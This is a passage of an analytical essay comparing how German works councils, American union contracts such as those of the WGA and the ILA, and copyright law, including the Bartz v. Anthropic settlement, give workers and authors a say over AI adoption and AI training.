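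So the council's veto is a right to have an outsider decide, and in a close dispute that outsider is one person. This is weaker than a power to refuse outright but much stronger than the right to comment that New York parents had over the draft school guidelines. The employer also pays for the board and has to wait for its ruling. Covington warns that these proceedings often delay projects substantially, so a company in a hurry may offer better terms to avoid them.

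### Where the veto ends

The council's rights are weaker when the employer wants to cut jobs. If the software works well enough that the company plans to close a department of 150 agents, the closure is an operational change under section 111. The company must then inform the council and negotiate two documents with it under section 112.

The first is the reconciliation of interests, an agreement on whether, when and how the department closes. The council can negotiate over it but cannot force the company to agree. If talks fail, including those at the conciliation board, the company may close the department. The second is the social plan, which compensates employees harmed by the change, for instance with severance pay or retraining. The council can have the conciliation board impose this plan over the employer's objection.

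The council can therefore delay the job cuts and make them more expensive, but it cannot forbid them. Even the delay is not guaranteed, because only some courts will grant an injunction if a company starts dismissing people before the talks are over. Covington calls the remedy "controversial". Employees may at least have a claim for compensation.

German employers must hear the works council before dismissing an employee, and a notice given without that hearing is void. If the council objects to an ordinary dismissal, the employer can still go ahead. The employee must then sue, and can usually keep working while the case continues. *Organized Labor Versus Robots?* (2025), by Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker, describes the council as having a veto over dismissals that only a labour court can overrule, which overstates its power over ordinary dismissals.

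A works council has more power over software that monitors a customer service agent than over software that replaces her. A chatbot that answers customers without involving any staff might record nothing about employees, in which case section 87(1) no. 6 would give the council no say over it. The law dates from a time when new machines usually changed people's jobs but left most of them employed, so it gives the most protection to employees who keep their jobs.

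Councils can partly make up for this by trading their consent for concessions. Findeisen and colleagues note that councils have no official mandate to negotiate wages, but their other powers are strong enough to give employers a reason to cooperate on pay. The same should hold for jobs. A council that can delay the scoring software might agree to it quickly in return for a promise of no redundancies for two years. The law doesn't entitle the council to that promise, and whether it gets one depends on how badly the employer wants the software.

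### The Hamburg ChatGPT case

In January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court ruled on one way for an employer to avoid the works council's veto. The employer, a global medical technology manufacturer, let its staff use ChatGPT at work through private accounts and at their own expense, and published guidelines for doing so. The works council sought an injunction to bar staff from using ChatGPT and to have the guidelines taken off the company's intranet (Fingerle and Schubert, 2024).

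The court refused. According to the law firm Bird & Bird, it saw no danger of surveillance, because employees used ChatGPT voluntarily and only through a web browser, and the employer could not look into their private accounts. LexBlog adds that the council's claims under two other paragraphs of section 87, on employees' conduct and on health, also failed. German courts require the council's agreement for rules on how people behave at the workplace, but not for rules on how they do their work. The court treated the ChatGPT guidelines as rules on how employees do their work.

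This is a narrow ruling. It came from a court of first instance in urgent proceedings, and other courts need not follow it. It also depended on the accounts being private. If the company had bought licences and could see who used them and for what, the council would have had a much better case. Almost two years later, Südwesttextil still treated the Hamburg case as an exception to the rule that AI systems normally need the council's agreement.

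The ruling leaves employers with an odd incentive to have employees bring their own AI, because doing so avoids codetermination. Most large companies will probably not want to, because staff would then paste company information into accounts the company doesn't control. The case also shows that a works council doesn't always want what individual employees want. Using ChatGPT was voluntary at the firm, and the council asked the court to stop the employees who chose to use it.

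### What happens to workers when machines arrive

Economists used to worry that giving workers a say would discourage investment, because owners would expect workers to claim part of the return once the machines were in place. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining tested this for board seats in *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021). A German reform freed certain companies incorporated after August 1994 from having to give workers a third of their board seats, but kept the requirement for those incorporated earlier. Companies founded just before and just after the cut-off are otherwise much alike, so differences between them probably come from worker representation on the board. The companies with worker representatives had more capital and did not pay noticeably higher wages.

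Workers with a third of the board seats can't win a vote, so votes are unlikely to explain the result. The paper suggests that regular contact between workers and owners makes it easier to agree on investments. This is good evidence on boards but not much evidence on works councils, which have a veto and no board seats.

Findeisen and colleagues studied whether works councils affect what happens to workers when a plant adopts industrial robots. They used a survey of about 15,000 German establishments to identify plants that installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018, then linked those plants to official records of each worker's jobs and pay. They matched workers at these plants with similar workers elsewhere in the same industry and occupation, and followed both groups over time. They did this separately for plants with and without a works council and compared the results.

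When robots arrived, existing workers became about 4 percentage points more likely to keep their jobs, but only in plants with a works council. Employment among older workers rose by 2 points. Councils also raised the wages of older workers and of those doing routine manual tasks by around 3.5 per cent, mainly by preventing pay cuts. Plants with councils already trained a larger share of their staff than plants without them, and the gap grew from about 5 percentage points to about 15 around the time the robots arrived, before narrowing again.

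Findeisen and colleagues split the plants by how hard it would be to replace workers who left. Where replacements were scarce, plants kept their staff at similar rates with or without a council, presumably because managers needed them. The council made a difference only where workers were easy to replace. If rights were worth little without leverage, as the concentration argument holds, we would expect councils to make the least difference for the workers employers needed least.

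I would not lean on this too heavily, a cautious reader might say, and there are three good reasons for caution.

Plants where employees have set up a council may differ in other ways that also protect jobs, and an effect of 4 percentage points is modest. The robots also took over only some tasks, in plants that still needed plenty of people. An AI system that could do an agent's entire job would be a harder test of whether councils protect jobs.

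Evidence on AI itself is thinner. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker Voice and AI Adoption*, a project on German works councils, describes the influence of worker voice as "largely unstudied". *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace* (Krzywdzinski and Wotschack, 2026), the most detailed survey so far, is based on telephone interviews in 2025 with managers at 440 German companies and works council members at 233 of them. It found that 62 per cent of the companies used AI in regular operations, up from 50 per cent a year earlier. The number with an agreement specifically about AI rose from 4 to 31, so most companies that used AI still had none, although some had general agreements on IT.

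Among the companies that used AI and saw productivity gains, 40 per cent had used some of the gains to cut staff, while 70 per cent had used them to reduce overtime. Every company in the survey had a works council, so the survey cannot show whether the councils influenced these choices. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack also found that companies treat their councils differently, even though the councils have the same legal rights. Some companies involve them regularly and in substance. In companies that don't, conflicts break out over how long a pilot project may run, whether the council may call in experts, and what happens to performance data.

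### Does codetermination slow adoption?

In September 2026 the German employers' federation, the BDA, called for employers to be allowed to make provisional decisions in especially urgent cases without waiting for the works council or the conciliation board. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Arbeitgeber* reports that the BDA also wants deadlines for negotiations over closures and layoffs. Once a deadline passed, employers could go ahead and councils could review the decision afterwards. The metalworkers' union IG Metall replied the next day that councils protect employees' health and rights and need strengthening, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *IG Metall* (2026).

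Individual projects can stall, but the evidence is mixed on whether councils leave German companies with less technology. Findeisen and colleagues found that councils did not hinder the adoption of robots. Plants with councils bought better robots, though not more of them, and their productivity grew faster afterwards. Earlier research on digital technology in general found that establishments with councils had less of it, except where many employees did physically demanding work. For generative AI, Friedrich and Kagerl (2026), in *Künstliche Intelligenz in deutschen Betrieben*, found that the share of establishments using it rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 24 per cent in 2025. Large establishments are the most likely both to use it and to have a council, so a simple comparison of establishments with and without councils would reflect size more than codetermination.

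The employers have a point about the breadth of the veto. Nearly all modern software records who did what and when, so the monitoring provision now covers many routine updates that aren't meant to monitor staff. Deadlines for the conciliation board would solve much of that problem. Letting employers start using software before the council agrees would be a bigger change. Once the call centre had reorganised its shifts around the scoring software, the council would have to argue for removing a working system, and the employer would no longer lose anything by delaying an agreement.

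According to Covington, the governing coalition wants to make it easier and faster to introduce AI while respecting codetermination, and has left employers and unions to work out how. They have not agreed on how. The union federation DGB had asked for new, clear rules on codetermination in *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2026). *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026) reports that in December the two sides agreed on a joint position about AI's opportunities for the economy but not on the role of codetermination.

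### Workplaces without a council

These rights don't help employees who have no council. Ostfriesen-Zeitung cites a study by the employer-friendly German Economic Institute, which found that only 7 per cent of workplaces have one. Because these workplaces are mostly large, councils cover about one in three private-sector employees, down from one in two in 1996. In 2015, according to Findeisen and colleagues, councils represented 89 per cent of workers in plants with more than 500 employees and 9 per cent in plants with between five and 50.

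Reforming section 87 would not reverse the decline in works council coverage since 1996, because employees have to set up a council themselves. In a call centre with high turnover, few people may stay long enough to find that worthwhile. The decline has little to do with AI, but it means that a legal right can remain in full force while fewer people are able to use it.

### What EU law adds

The EU's AI Act applies to workplaces with and without works councils. Article 26(7) requires employers to inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before they put a high-risk AI system into use. High-risk systems include those that allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or evaluate performance, so the call-centre software qualifies. The duty gives workers no right to object. The law firm Freshfields notes that it also leaves stronger national rights in place. It therefore adds little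 for a German works council but more for staff without one.

When the EU adopted the Act in 2024, it set this duty to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules for employment to December 2027 at the latest. Neither date affects the German rights or the Act's ban on AI that infers employees' emotions at work. That ban has applied since February 2025, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes, so a call centre may not score its agents on how cheerful they sound, even if its works council agrees.

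Rules on algorithmic management, meaning the use of software to direct, assess or discipline workers, are so far strongest for people who work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders. The Platform Work Directive requires a human to make any decision to suspend or dismiss them, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose rules on algorithmic management for workers generally, which would cover the call centre too.

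The union-linked Hans-Böckler-Stiftung's *Mitbestimmte Unternehmen sind bei Digitalisierung erfolgreicher* warns, however, that another EU plan, a company form for the whole EU called "EU Inc.", is a massive threat to codetermination. The threat is greatest to workers' seats on supervisory boards, because these depend on a company's legal form. Works councils are tied to the workplace, so staff at a call centre in Germany can elect one whatever legal form their employer takes.

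## Writers and dockworkers: limits on automation won by contract

American employers decide on automation themselves unless a contract or statute limits them. If the German call centre were in Ohio, its managers could install the scoring software, or replace the agents with a chatbot, without asking anyone. Two unions have won contracts that limit automation: the Writers Guild of America (WGA), which represents film and television writers, and the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which represents dockworkers on the East and Gulf Coasts. The WGA contract stops studios from using AI drafts to pay writers less, and the ILA contract bars some machines from the ports.

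### What an employer has to bargain over

American law requires an employer to bargain with a recognised union over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment". Congress deliberately left open which subjects that phrase covers, according to the law review note *Job Security, Managerial Prerogatives, and First National Maintenance*. A union may not strike to force a concession on a subject the phrase doesn't cover. Even on a covered subject, the employer only has to bargain in good faith. If talks deadlock, it can put its last offer into effect, whereas in Germany a conciliation board would step in.

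Two Supreme Court cases largely define which decisions employers must bargain over. In *Fibreboard* (1964), a manufacturer had dismissed its maintenance staff and hired a contractor to do the same work in the same plant. The Court ruled that the company should have bargained first, since it had invested no capital and its basic operation had not changed. Justice Potter Stewart agreed, but wrote separately that employers need not bargain over decisions at the "core of entrepreneurial control", such as investing in labour-saving machinery.

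The second case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *First National Maintenance Corp. v. NLRB* (1981). A cleaning company had dropped a nursing home as a client after a dispute over its fee, and laid off its employees who worked there. The Court held that an employer must bargain over such a decision only if the benefit to labour relations outweighs the burden on the business. Here it did not, so the company had to bargain only over the effects of the decision. In a footnote, the Court declined to say whether employers must bargain over decisions to automate.

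The National Labor Relations Board, which applies the law, didn't settle the matter either. In a 1984 case about moving research work to another site, two members asked whether the decision depended on labour costs, while a third, according to the law professor David Allen Larson, asked whether the union controlled a significant factor in the decision.

Suppose the Ohio call centre is unionised and its managers want to replace 150 agents with a chatbot. If they must bargain over the decision, they have to raise it before committing to it, and the union can offer concessions such as cheaper night shifts in return for keeping the agents. If they must bargain only over the effects, they can decide to bring in the chatbot without bargaining. The union can then discuss severance pay, retraining and the order of layoffs, but it has little to offer in exchange.

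A chatbot subscription takes little capital and does the same work for the same customers, so it looks rather like Fibreboard's contractor. An employer would reply that choosing technology is what Stewart had in mind. The performers' union SAG-AFTRA took up the argument in May 2025, when it filed a charge with the Board alleging that the producer had replaced union work with an AI-generated Darth Vader voice in the video game *Fortnite* without bargaining. A union doesn't have to win this argument if its terms are already in a contract.

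### The writers: an AI draft counts for nothing

Film and television writers went on strike in May 2023. AI began as one of their lesser demands, but no issue resonated more during the nearly five-month strike, according to Fortune (2023). The Authors Guild notes that the studios were at first unwilling to negotiate on AI.

Article 72 of the WGA's 2023 agreement establishes that AI is not a writer, so the text it produces is not "literary material", the contract's term for what writers are hired to write. This mainly affects pay. Rewriting a screenplay pays less than writing the first draft, so a studio could generate a rough script and hire a writer at the lower rate to fix it. Under Article 72, the studio must pay that writer at least the full minimum for a screenplay, plus a supplement for working without assigned material, as if the AI script did not exist. The script also doesn't count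 as source material when the guild decides who gets credit. A second writer hired later to revise the first writer's version can be paid the ordinary rewrite rate.

These rules cover only AI material that nobody has published or otherwise exploited. A studio could have avoided them by putting an AI-generated script online first, so the companies also promised not to publish AI material for that purpose.

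A company that gives a writer AI-generated text to work from must disclose that AI generated it. It cannot require a writer to write with a program such as ChatGPT, though it can require plagiarism-checking software. Writers who want to use AI need the company's consent, and what they produce with it counts as their own work. The guild also has a consultation right, which lets it ask each company twice a year to meet and discuss how it uses AI.

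None of this forbids studios from generating scripts with AI. The pay rule applies only when a studio still wants a person to write or rewrite something, so if an AI script needed no further work, the studio would owe no writer the full rate. Copyright might then protect writers better than Article 72 does, because American law does not give copyright to text without a human author, and a studio would hesitate to film a script that anyone could copy.

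The 2023 agreement left open whether scripts may be used to train AI. It only preserved the writers' right to argue that such training breaks the contract or the law, according to the law firm Perkins Coie.

The WGA's next contract came in April 2026, after roughly three weeks of talks (Fortune, 2026). It keeps the earlier protections and adds a requirement that companies notify the guild when they license scripts for AI training. The guild can then ask for a meeting to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers, but it cannot block the deal or insist on a share.

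The duty to notify the guild is also narrow, applying only when an unaffiliated company pays for scripts to train a commercial system that is open to the public. A studio that trained a model for its own use would not have to tell the guild under this clause. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the guild's page for members, describes the notice as "including any remuneration for writers". This overstates the gain, because the contract requires only a discussion of remuneration, "if any".

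The guild's more urgent problem in 2026 was its health fund, which was running short because medical costs had risen and the industry was offering fewer jobs. The WGA's summary of the deal projects at least $321 million in additional contributions, $280 million of it new money from the companies. In return, the negotiators accepted a four-year term, according to WGA East's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ*. The AI terms will therefore normally stay the same until May 2030, a long time given how fast AI is changing.

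Other Hollywood unions bargained for different terms. The actors' 2026 agreement sets up a bargaining process for producers who want a synthetic performer in a role that a person would otherwise play. The directors got an employer-funded programme to help them adapt to AI, according to Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* (2026).

### The dockworkers: a ban and a procedure

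In October 2024 the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) closed container ports from Maine to Texas for three days, in its first coastwide strike since 1977. The employers agreed to raise top hourly pay from $39 to $63 over six years, but Fortune (2025) reports that the truce depended on a deal about automation by 15 January. The two sides reached that deal about a week before the deadline. Nearly 99 per cent of the members who voted approved it, according to the ILA's *Rank-and-File Members of International Longshoremen's Association At Atlantic and Gulf Coast Ports* (2025).

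The *Master Contract* published by USMX, the employers' alliance, runs until 30 September 2030 and bars employers from building fully automated terminals or using fully automated equipment to handle containers during that time. It defines "fully automated" as "devoid of human interaction", so the ban does not cover a machine that does most of the job while someone supervises. A separate clause bars remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes, which lift containers on and off ships.

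Other new technology has to go through a procedure before the employer buys it:

1. The employer notifies the union of what it wants to introduce, how many people will work with it and how their jobs will change.
2. The employer and the local union have 120 days to negotiate, and the employer may demonstrate the technology for about 30 days in the meantime.
3. If they fail, a national committee with equal numbers from each side has 30 days to resolve what is left.
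4. Anything still open goes to an arbitrator within another 30 days. The arbitrator must rule within 30 days of the end of the hearing, and the ruling is binding.

If every stage takes its full time, the employer waits 210 days plus the length of the hearing. The union can delay a partly automated system and bargain over its staffing, but it cannot block the system forever. This power resembles a German works council's veto, except that it also covers machines that replace people and ends when the contract does.

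Yard cranes, which stack containers on land, have separate rules. Operators may control new ones remotely, but each crane must have its own operator whenever the terminal is serving trucks and a ship at the same time. When the terminal is only loading or unloading a ship, the number of operators can be negotiated locally. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* reports that a semi-automated terminal in Bayonne, New Jersey, had been able to assign several cranes to one worker, who placed containers by video feed. Cranes already in use keep their existing staffing.

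The ILA's president, Harold Daggett, said the contract gave "full protections against automation". The Maritime Executive points out that the union had earlier vowed to reject both automation and semi-automation. The union's members did well, but Daggett overstated their protections. The Port of Virginia, for example, already had 116 semi-autonomous cranes when the two sides made the deal and planned to add 36 more.

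Dockworkers have also taken money in exchange for accepting technology. In 1960, as shipping containers began to replace loose cargo, which needed far more people to load, an arbitration award set a fee on containers that ILA members had not packed or unpacked. The fee ranged from 35 cents a ton on conventional ships to $1 a ton on ships mostly fitted for containers. Employers still pay such royalties, and part of the money goes directly to dockworkers. The new contract removed a limit on these payments. Labor Notes expects the change to bring workers at busy ports tens of thousands of dollars more a year.

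### Where the leverage comes from

Dockworkers have leverage because so much trade passes through a small number of ports. The three-day strike pushed up shipping prices and left backlogs at 36 ports, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell (2025). The dockworkers also had help from both the sitting president and his successor, which a union cannot count on. President Biden declined to use a federal law that lets presidents seek a court order suspending such strikes, and Donald Trump, then president-elect, publicly backed the union against automation. Daggett gave Trump "full credit" for the deal.

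Automation threatens this leverage because a terminal that runs itself can keep operating during a strike. Labor Notes argues that this is one reason employers want automation. The ban therefore protects jobs now and preserves the union's ability to demand another ban in 2030.

Writers could stop new scripts in 2023, and actors were also on strike from July. But a writers' strike takes months to hurt studios, because they can release what they have already made. AI could lengthen that delay by supplying drafts during a strike, and Article 72 doesn't limit how many scripts a studio generates. If the models keep improving, a sceptical member might fairly expect the guild to have less bargaining power in 2030, whatever the contract now provides.

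That would fit the argument that rights follow usefulness. The guild's small gain on AI in 2026 is only weak evidence for this argument, because a shrinking industry and a health fund in financial trouble would have limited what the guild could win even without AI.

### Checking whether employers comply

The guild has met with every major studio about AI, as the 2023 contract allows. Its magazine, *Written By*, reported seeing no evidence of studios using AI to write scripts or assigning writers to work on AI material. No arbitration over Article 72 appears to have become public. Studios may be complying, or breaches may be going undetected. The guild relies heavily on members to report what they see, and a writer may not recognise an unlabelled AI draft.

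Dockworkers can check compliance more easily than writers can because new cranes are easy to see, though software is harder to spot. In June 2024 the ILA broke off contract talks after finding that a terminal in Mobile, Alabama, was processing trucks through an automated gate without union members. Under the new contract, the union can demand an audit of any technology that has been through the procedure, by an auditor both sides choose. A terminal that breaks the rules must pay $10,000 a day into the local royalty fund. If it refuses to acknowledge the violation, the union may withhold labour. The auditor reports to the joint committee, so outsiders may never learn of a breach.

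Journalists at Politico have shown that unions can enforce AI terms in a contract. Theirs required 60 days' notice and bargaining before the company introduced certain AI tools. In late 2025 an arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the agreement by using AI-generated live summaries of political events and a tool that wrote reports for subscribers. The journalists could read the output themselves, which made the breach much easier to prove than one inside a studio's script department.

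### Insiders and costs

Economists often object that such contracts protect people who already have good jobs at everyone else's expense. The dockworkers' contract partly supports this objection. In its first year, an experienced dockworker earned $45 an hour and a new one $27, and newcomers need four qualifying years to catch up. Importers pay for the extra staff and presumably pass some of the cost on to shoppers, few of whom earn as much as a senior crane operator. The writers' contract costs the public much less, but it too helps only those who get hired, since it guarantees the fee for a script but not that a studio will commission one.

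How much the dockworkers' ban holds back the ports depends on how much automation would improve them, and the evidence for improvement is mixed. The International Transport Forum concluded in *Container Port Automation* (2021) that automated ports are generally no more productive than conventional ones. McKinsey's *The Future of Automated Ports* (2018) found that automation cut operating costs by 15 to 35 per cent but reduced productivity by 7 to 15 per cent, partly because the machines handled exceptions poorly.

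Michael Nacht and Larry Henry reached a more favourable conclusion in a 2022 study of Los Angeles and Long Beach, commissioned by the West Coast employers. Between 2015 and 2021, paid hours for union dockworkers rose by 31.5 per cent at the two automated terminals and by 13.9 per cent at the others. This shows that a terminal can automate without shrinking its workforce, but not that automation creates jobs across a whole port, since the automated terminals attracted more cargo.

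So far, the ban has probably cost importers more in wages than in slower cargo handling. That could change before 2030, because most of this evidence predates recent advances in AI, and better AI should help most with handling exceptions. East Coast ports cannot test this, because their contract forbids full automation however good it becomes.

### Workers without a union

Few American workers could negotiate a contract like these. In 2024 only 5.9 per cent of private-sector employees belonged to a union, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, whereas works councils cover about one in three in Germany. Paolo Natali argues in The New Republic's *Who Should Own the Robots?* that AI will make organising harder still, because it eliminates jobs before the people in them see themselves as a group. He bases this largely on anecdotes about software engineers, who rarely joined unions before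 AI either. But timing is a real problem, because organising a workplace and negotiating a first contract often take more than a year, and a company can replace a support team with AI in much less.

State legislatures could fill the gap, but their bills mostly concern notice and human review. In 2025, California's legislature passed the "No Robo Bosses Act," which would have required employers to tell workers about automated systems used in employment decisions and barred employers from relying solely on such a system to discipline or fire anyone. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, objecting that its notice rules would cover even innocuous tools. Legislators brought the idea back in 2026, along with a proposal for 90 days' notice of layoffs caused by AI, but neither proposal would give workers a say in whether their employer automates.

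Illinois has gone further than California in requiring notice. Since January 2026, employers there have had to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, discipline and dismissal, and may not use it in ways that discriminate. A 2024 New York law bars state agencies from using automated decision systems to displace existing employees, but it doesn't protect workers outside state government. The federal government could still preempt some state rules for private employers.

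New York also tried to find out how many layoffs AI causes. Large employers there must warn the state before mass layoffs, and in March 2025 the labour department added a checkbox to the form for layoffs due to automation. By early 2026, none of the roughly 160 companies that had filed notices had ticked it. AI may have caused few of those layoffs, but companies also have little reason to volunteer the information, and no one negotiating with them to ask for it.

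## Authors and AI companies: who decides what models are trained on

Most people whose writing is used to train AI models have no union contract with the companies that build them. They do have copyright, which lets authors stop others from copying their work, and many have sued over whether it covers AI training. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the case with the largest payout, authors and publishers won $1.5 billion but no say over what Anthropic trains on.

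### The ruling of June 2025

Between early 2021 and July 2022, Anthropic downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate libraries. It later had legal doubts about training on them. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to get "all the books in the world" another way. Turvey emailed major publishers about licences but let the conversations lapse. His team bought millions of print books instead, many of them second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

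The novelist Andrea Bartz and two non-fiction writers, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued in August 2024. Anthropic relied on fair use, an American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. In June 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), gave separate answers for separate uses of the books:

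- Training a model on them was fair use.
- Scanning a book that Anthropic had bought, and destroying the paper copy, was also fair use.
- Keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not.

Judge William Alsup compared training to reading, since nobody pays an author each time they remember a novel or learn from its style. The authors did not allege that Claude had given users any of their text, and they can sue if it ever does. They argued that AI would produce a flood of competing books and that Anthropic had deprived them of a market in training licences. Alsup assumed that both claims were true but decided that neither counted against Anthropic. He thought the first was like complaining that schools teach children to write, and he rejected the second because copyright law does not entitle authors to that market. If he is right, authors lose their main means of controlling who trains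 on their books, which is to sell or refuse licences.

The comparison with schoolchildren is weak because a model can write far more books, far faster, than any child. Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court rejected it two days later in *Kadrey v. Meta*. He thought that a flood of AI-written books could often make training unlawful, but Meta won because the authors had produced too little evidence of that harm. Contreras (2026), a law professor's summary of the cases, describes Chhabria's view of training as "usually not fair use". The Authors Guild complained that Alsup had ruled before the two sides finished gathering evidence about harm to authors.

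### What the settlement paid for

Alsup ordered a trial over the pirated library. Damages for ordinary infringement start at $750 per work and can reach $150,000 if the infringement is wilful. For the 482,460 works on the final list, the maximum would have been about $72 billion. The two sides agreed to settle in August 2025, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the same court gave final approval in July 2026 (*Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026).

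The $1.5 billion comes to about $3,000 per work, before lawyers' fees and costs. To qualify, a book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent. Its copyright owner also must have registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. These rules, along with duplicates, explain why the list is much shorter than the seven million files. Several Italian publishers and some writers who had never registered their books asked to join. The court refused, but they can still sue separately.

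The authors gave up their claims over Anthropic's past copying of the listed books, including copying for training. They kept any claims about Claude's output and about anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards, so Anthropic did not get a licence for the future. Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files but could keep its models. It stated that it had not trained any commercially released model on the two pirate libraries covered by the settlement. Some objectors wanted a licensing scheme, credit in Claude's answers, or the deletion of models, but the court said these requests went beyond the settlement. Because the case ended there, no appeals court reviewed Alsup's decision that training is fair use.

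The official settlement website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, scheduled first payments of about 70 per cent of each award for the week of 23 November 2026. Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026) puts that instalment at $2,203.56 per book and notes that the company's stock market listing made the rest due within 30 days. *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that money started to arrive that week. By default, an author with a traditional publisher gets half the award, or roughly $1,500 per book in total.

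These authors obtained a substantial sum through the law even though Anthropic already had their books. This is evidence against the stronger versions of the concentration argument, in which people's rights are worth only as much as their usefulness. However, the sum is less than 2 per cent of the value of Anthropic's share offering, and it did not change who decides what the next model is trained on.

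### Consent, payment or neither

In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972), the lawyers Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed proposed a way to classify such outcomes that separates who holds a right from how the law protects it. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the right must buy it from its holder at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, they can take it without asking if they pay a price that someone else sets, usually a court.

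A property rule leaves the decision with the owner, but it works badly when a buyer needs the consent of many owners. Calabresi and Melamed imagined a town that wants to turn a tract of land with a thousand owners into a park. Any owner can hold out for more money, so the town may never get its park, even if a sale at a fair price would benefit everyone. AI companies make a similar argument about having to get permission from the many owners of the books they train on.

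Copyright normally works as a property rule, so a publisher that wants to print Bartz's next novel needs her agreement. Under Alsup's ruling on training, the AI company decides whether to train on a book, and it owes the author nothing beyond the price of a copy. If it buys the copy second-hand, it pays the bookseller and the author receives nothing.

| Arrangement | Who decides about training | What happens if the author does nothing |
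|---|---|---|
| Property rule | The author | The company may not train on the book |
| Opt-out | The author, if she objects in the right form | The company may train and pays nothing |
| Liability rule | The company | The company may train and pays a set price |
| Fair use | The company | The company may train and pays nothing |

The settlement resembles a liability rule applied after the fact. Anthropic took the books first, and most of the copyright owners then accepted a price that lawyers negotiated and a judge approved. That price, $3,000 per book, is far more than a used paperback costs, so other AI companies have a reason to buy copies but still no reason to ask authors for permission.

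American courts have not settled whether training AI models on copyrighted work is fair use. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) saw judges converging on the view that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative, which favours fair use, but disagreeing sharply on other points. Music publishers are suing Anthropic over song lyrics. At one hearing in October 2026, the judge seemed open to the company's defence, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. At a later hearing she called its arguments "slippery", as Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reported.

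At least one owner has refused to license its text for AI training and won in court. Ross Intelligence built a legal search tool using summaries of court decisions from Westlaw, a research service owned by Thomson Reuters. According to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted Material Is Fair Use*, Thomson Reuters argued that it had refused Ross a licence and that Ross then got the text through another company. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld Thomson Reuters' victory. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls this the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use.

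Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, argues on behalf of copyright owners that the reasoning applies well beyond Ross. It may not apply to novelists' claims, however. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, pointed out before the ruling that Ross's tool did not generate text and that it competed directly with Westlaw. A novelist would find it much harder to show that Claude is a substitute for her book.

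### Opt-outs and the cost of objecting

The European Union lets copyright owners opt out of commercial training. Its 2019 copyright directive allows companies to copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them, unless the owner has expressly reserved the right. For online works, the reservation should be machine-readable. Since August 2025, the AI Act has also required developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these reservations and to publish a summary of their training data.

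An opt-out gives owners a right to refuse, but they bear the cost of refusing. Suppose a photographer would pay $50 to keep her archive out of a model, and the developer would gain $30 from using it. If finding and marking every copy online takes her a day's work worth $80, she will not object, and the developer will train on the archive without paying her. If the developer had to ask first, it would have to offer her at least $50 for a $30 gain, so it would leave the archive alone.

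An opt-in rule can also go wrong. If the archive were worth $70 to the developer and contacting her cost $40, the developer would not contact her, even though it would gain more from the archive than she would lose. The better default depends on how much people mind and who can communicate more cheaply. AI companies have a strong case that they cannot write to millions of people, but it is weaker when a few publishers control most of the books they want, as Turvey's emails suggest.

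An opt-out from AI training may not count if software cannot read it. In Germany, the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit that had used one of his pictures in building a dataset for AI training. The picture appeared on a photo agency's website, which had a notice in ordinary English barring automated programs. In December 2025 a Hamburg appeals court ruled against him, partly because it was not convinced that software in 2021 could have interpreted such a notice. Authors face a further problem because nobody can add a machine-readable notice to a copy held by a pirate library.

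The Bartz settlement also used an opt-out. Owners filed 350 valid requests to leave, covering 1,802 works, or 0.4 per cent of the list. Most of the others presumably wanted the money, since owners claimed payment for 91.3 per cent of the works. But one author in Mexico, who could not understand the English notice and had suffered a stroke, missed the deadline by seven weeks. The court excused her, but refused a late request from a Californian lawyer who had received at least one notice, so he is still bound by the settlement.

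European courts have limited what developers can do under the opt-out system. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised German song lyrics and could repeat them. The court held that the exception for data mining did not cover this, so developers need consent for memorised text. In March 2026 the European Parliament called for more disclosure and fair payment in a non-binding resolution.

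British law still requires AI companies to get permission before using copyrighted work for commercial training. In December 2024 the government proposed letting them use it unless the rights holder opted out, and musicians and writers objected. Of those who answered the government's consultation through the online form, 88 per cent wanted to require a licence in every case and 3 per cent supported the government's plan. In March 2026 ministers said they no longer had a preferred option.

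British authors still lacked control over AI training after the government retreated. Getty Images had sued the AI company Stability AI in London over training on its photographs, but dropped that part of the case because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court also ruled that the finished model was not itself an infringing copy. British copyright owners therefore have formal authority over training in Britain, but a company can train a model elsewhere and sell it to them.

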